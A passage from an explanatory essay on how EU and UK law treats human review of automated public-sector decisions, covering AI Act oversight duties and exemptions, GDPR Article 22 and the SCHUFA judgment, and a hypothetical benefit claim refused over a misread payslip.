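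The fourth example would probably cover a European version of the tool that flagged discrepancies in benefit files in Chohlas-Wood's simulation. A public authority that added such a tool to extraction software that was otherwise exempt could therefore make the whole system high-risk.

According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. But the second and third examples are exempt partly because a case handler has to review the information. An exempt system is not subject to the Act's rules on human oversight, so the exemption can depend on a review whose quality the Act does not regulate. The provider still has to document its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the system in an EU database.

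The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, left Article 6(3) and the article on human oversight unchanged. As the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, it did postpone the duties for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
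| AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems already in service on the new date need to comply only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. The more detailed requirements, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, concern what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

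- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article states how many cases an overseer may handle in an hour or what share of wrong outputs they should catch. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, but no equivalent rule requires anyone to measure the reviewer's accuracy. The duty about automation bias is especially weak because it concerns awareness, and a clerk who is aware of the bias can still miss errors.

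A court could still read "effectively" and "support" as requiring enough time for each case. The Act is also stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have confirmed it separately. This resembles independent entry more than a second signature, though both people see the match they are confirming.

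Technical standards should provide more detail. The Act presumes that a system built to an official "harmonised" standard complies with the requirements that standard covers. The standards are late, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on providers' quality management. The European Commission also plans guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

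### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk under the AI Act. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

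The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to pay what they owe and sends the scores to lenders. OQ, a loan applicant, was refused credit and asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

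Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated and refusing credit is plainly significant, so the dispute was about whether a score could be a decision. The court held that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that strong reliance on the score was enough even if bank staff took part in the decision.

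The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could not find out how SCHUFA had calculated the score, because the bank would not know and SCHUFA would not have to give the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the article therefore applies even if the person never invokes it.

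### An extracted income that settles a claim

The SCHUFA judgment concerned a predictive score, so applying it to data extraction is an inference. Suppose a housing benefit is open to people who earn up to €1,500 a month. A claimant earns €1,390, but the extraction system misreads the amount on her payslip as €1,930. Ordinary software compares that figure with the limit and drafts a refusal, which an officer approves.

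A bank can still lend to someone with a low SCHUFA score, but the benefit officer must refuse Anna's claim if her income is over the limit. The extracted income figure therefore determines the outcome of her claim even more than a SCHUFA score determines the outcome of a loan application. If the officer sees only that figure and clicks "approve" on the refusal, the decision is probably based solely on automated processing.

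There are two reasons to doubt that the extraction itself counts as a decision. First, the court worded its answer for probability values, whereas an income is a fact printed on a page. This difference may not matter much, because Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling" and so isn't limited to profiling. Second, the gap in protection is smaller here. The benefit office holds the payslip and takes the decision, so Anna can ask it about both. A court might therefore ask only whether the officer's approval was real. If it wasn't, the office would need a law that allows automated refusals and protects claimants.

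The AI Act probably leads to a similar result. The draft guidelines' rule on combined systems refers to several *AI* systems, and comparing an income with a limit needs no AI, so that rule may not apply. But the European Commission also denies the exemption to preparatory functions whose output materially influences the examination of an individual case, as Anna's extracted income does. If the officer also had to read the payslip, the arrangement would look more like the exempt example of medical summaries.

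### How regulators recognise token review

In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

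The European Commission sets a similar test for AI that compares completed decisions with past ones. Before anyone changes a decision because of the comparison, a person must carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review that includes what the original decision-maker considered. The system should therefore flag a discrepancy and give information about it.

In its guidance on AI and data protection, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a system's recommendation and consider other factors. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

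In Anna's case, these tests require the officer to have the payslip, understand the income rules and be able to change the figure. An officer with all three could still miss the swapped digits. A high rate of agreement with the extracted figures would not show whether officers had really checked them. Planting errors to see whether officers catch them would give better evidence, but none of these tests requires it.

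### The UK's new rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they relied on profiling to reach the decision. It also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

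UK organisations can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British authority could therefore automate a refusal based on a payslip, subject to these safeguards. It would need either the claimant's explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest to automate a refusal based on a medical report.

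For most data, this moves the required human check from before the decision to after it, and only people who ask get one. That works best when the authority can fully undo a mistake. Back payments may make up for a benefit that arrives two months late, but not if the claimant has lost their home in the meantime.

### Whether mandatory oversight helps

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that people generally can't do what these policies require. He argues that the policies then do harm by making flawed systems look safe to adopt and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to whoever approved the output.

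The experiments on reviewers support the first part of this argument only in some cases. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most digit errors, so an officer who compared Anna's income with the payslip would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. But the participants missed most figures that broke a definition, and a benefit claim can depend on a definition, such as whether a one-off bonus counts as income.

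Anna's case also shows how a weak review can leave someone worse off than no review. If a court accepts the officer's click as real involvement, the refusal is no longer solely automated, and Anna loses the legal safeguards for automated decisions. The office has an incentive to add just enough review to avoid those safeguards.

Defenders of mandatory oversight reply that it does more than catch errors. It also makes an identifiable person responsible for the decision, with the power to reverse it, and gives the people affected someone to complain to. Their complaints are useful because they often know things the reviewer doesn't. Anna would immediately recognise €1,930 as wrong if the refusal letter showed the figure.

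This is a good reason to name a responsible official and give people an easy way to object, but a weaker reason to have an officer approve every claim. Under the GDPR, Anna can see the data the office holds about her and have a wrong income corrected. Article 86 of the AI Act will also entitle people to an explanation of the system's role in decisions based on most of the high-risk uses in Annex III. None of these rights depends on an officer having approved the claim first.

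Objections can't replace audits, however. People may rarely appeal, and Cigna expected few of its patients to do so. If the system understates a claimant's income, the claimant also has little reason to report the mistake.

Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that their planned form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and submit that evidence to public review. For checks on extracted fields, some of this evidence would be quick to collect. If each check takes half a minute, testing officers on 100 payslips with planted errors would take less than an hour.
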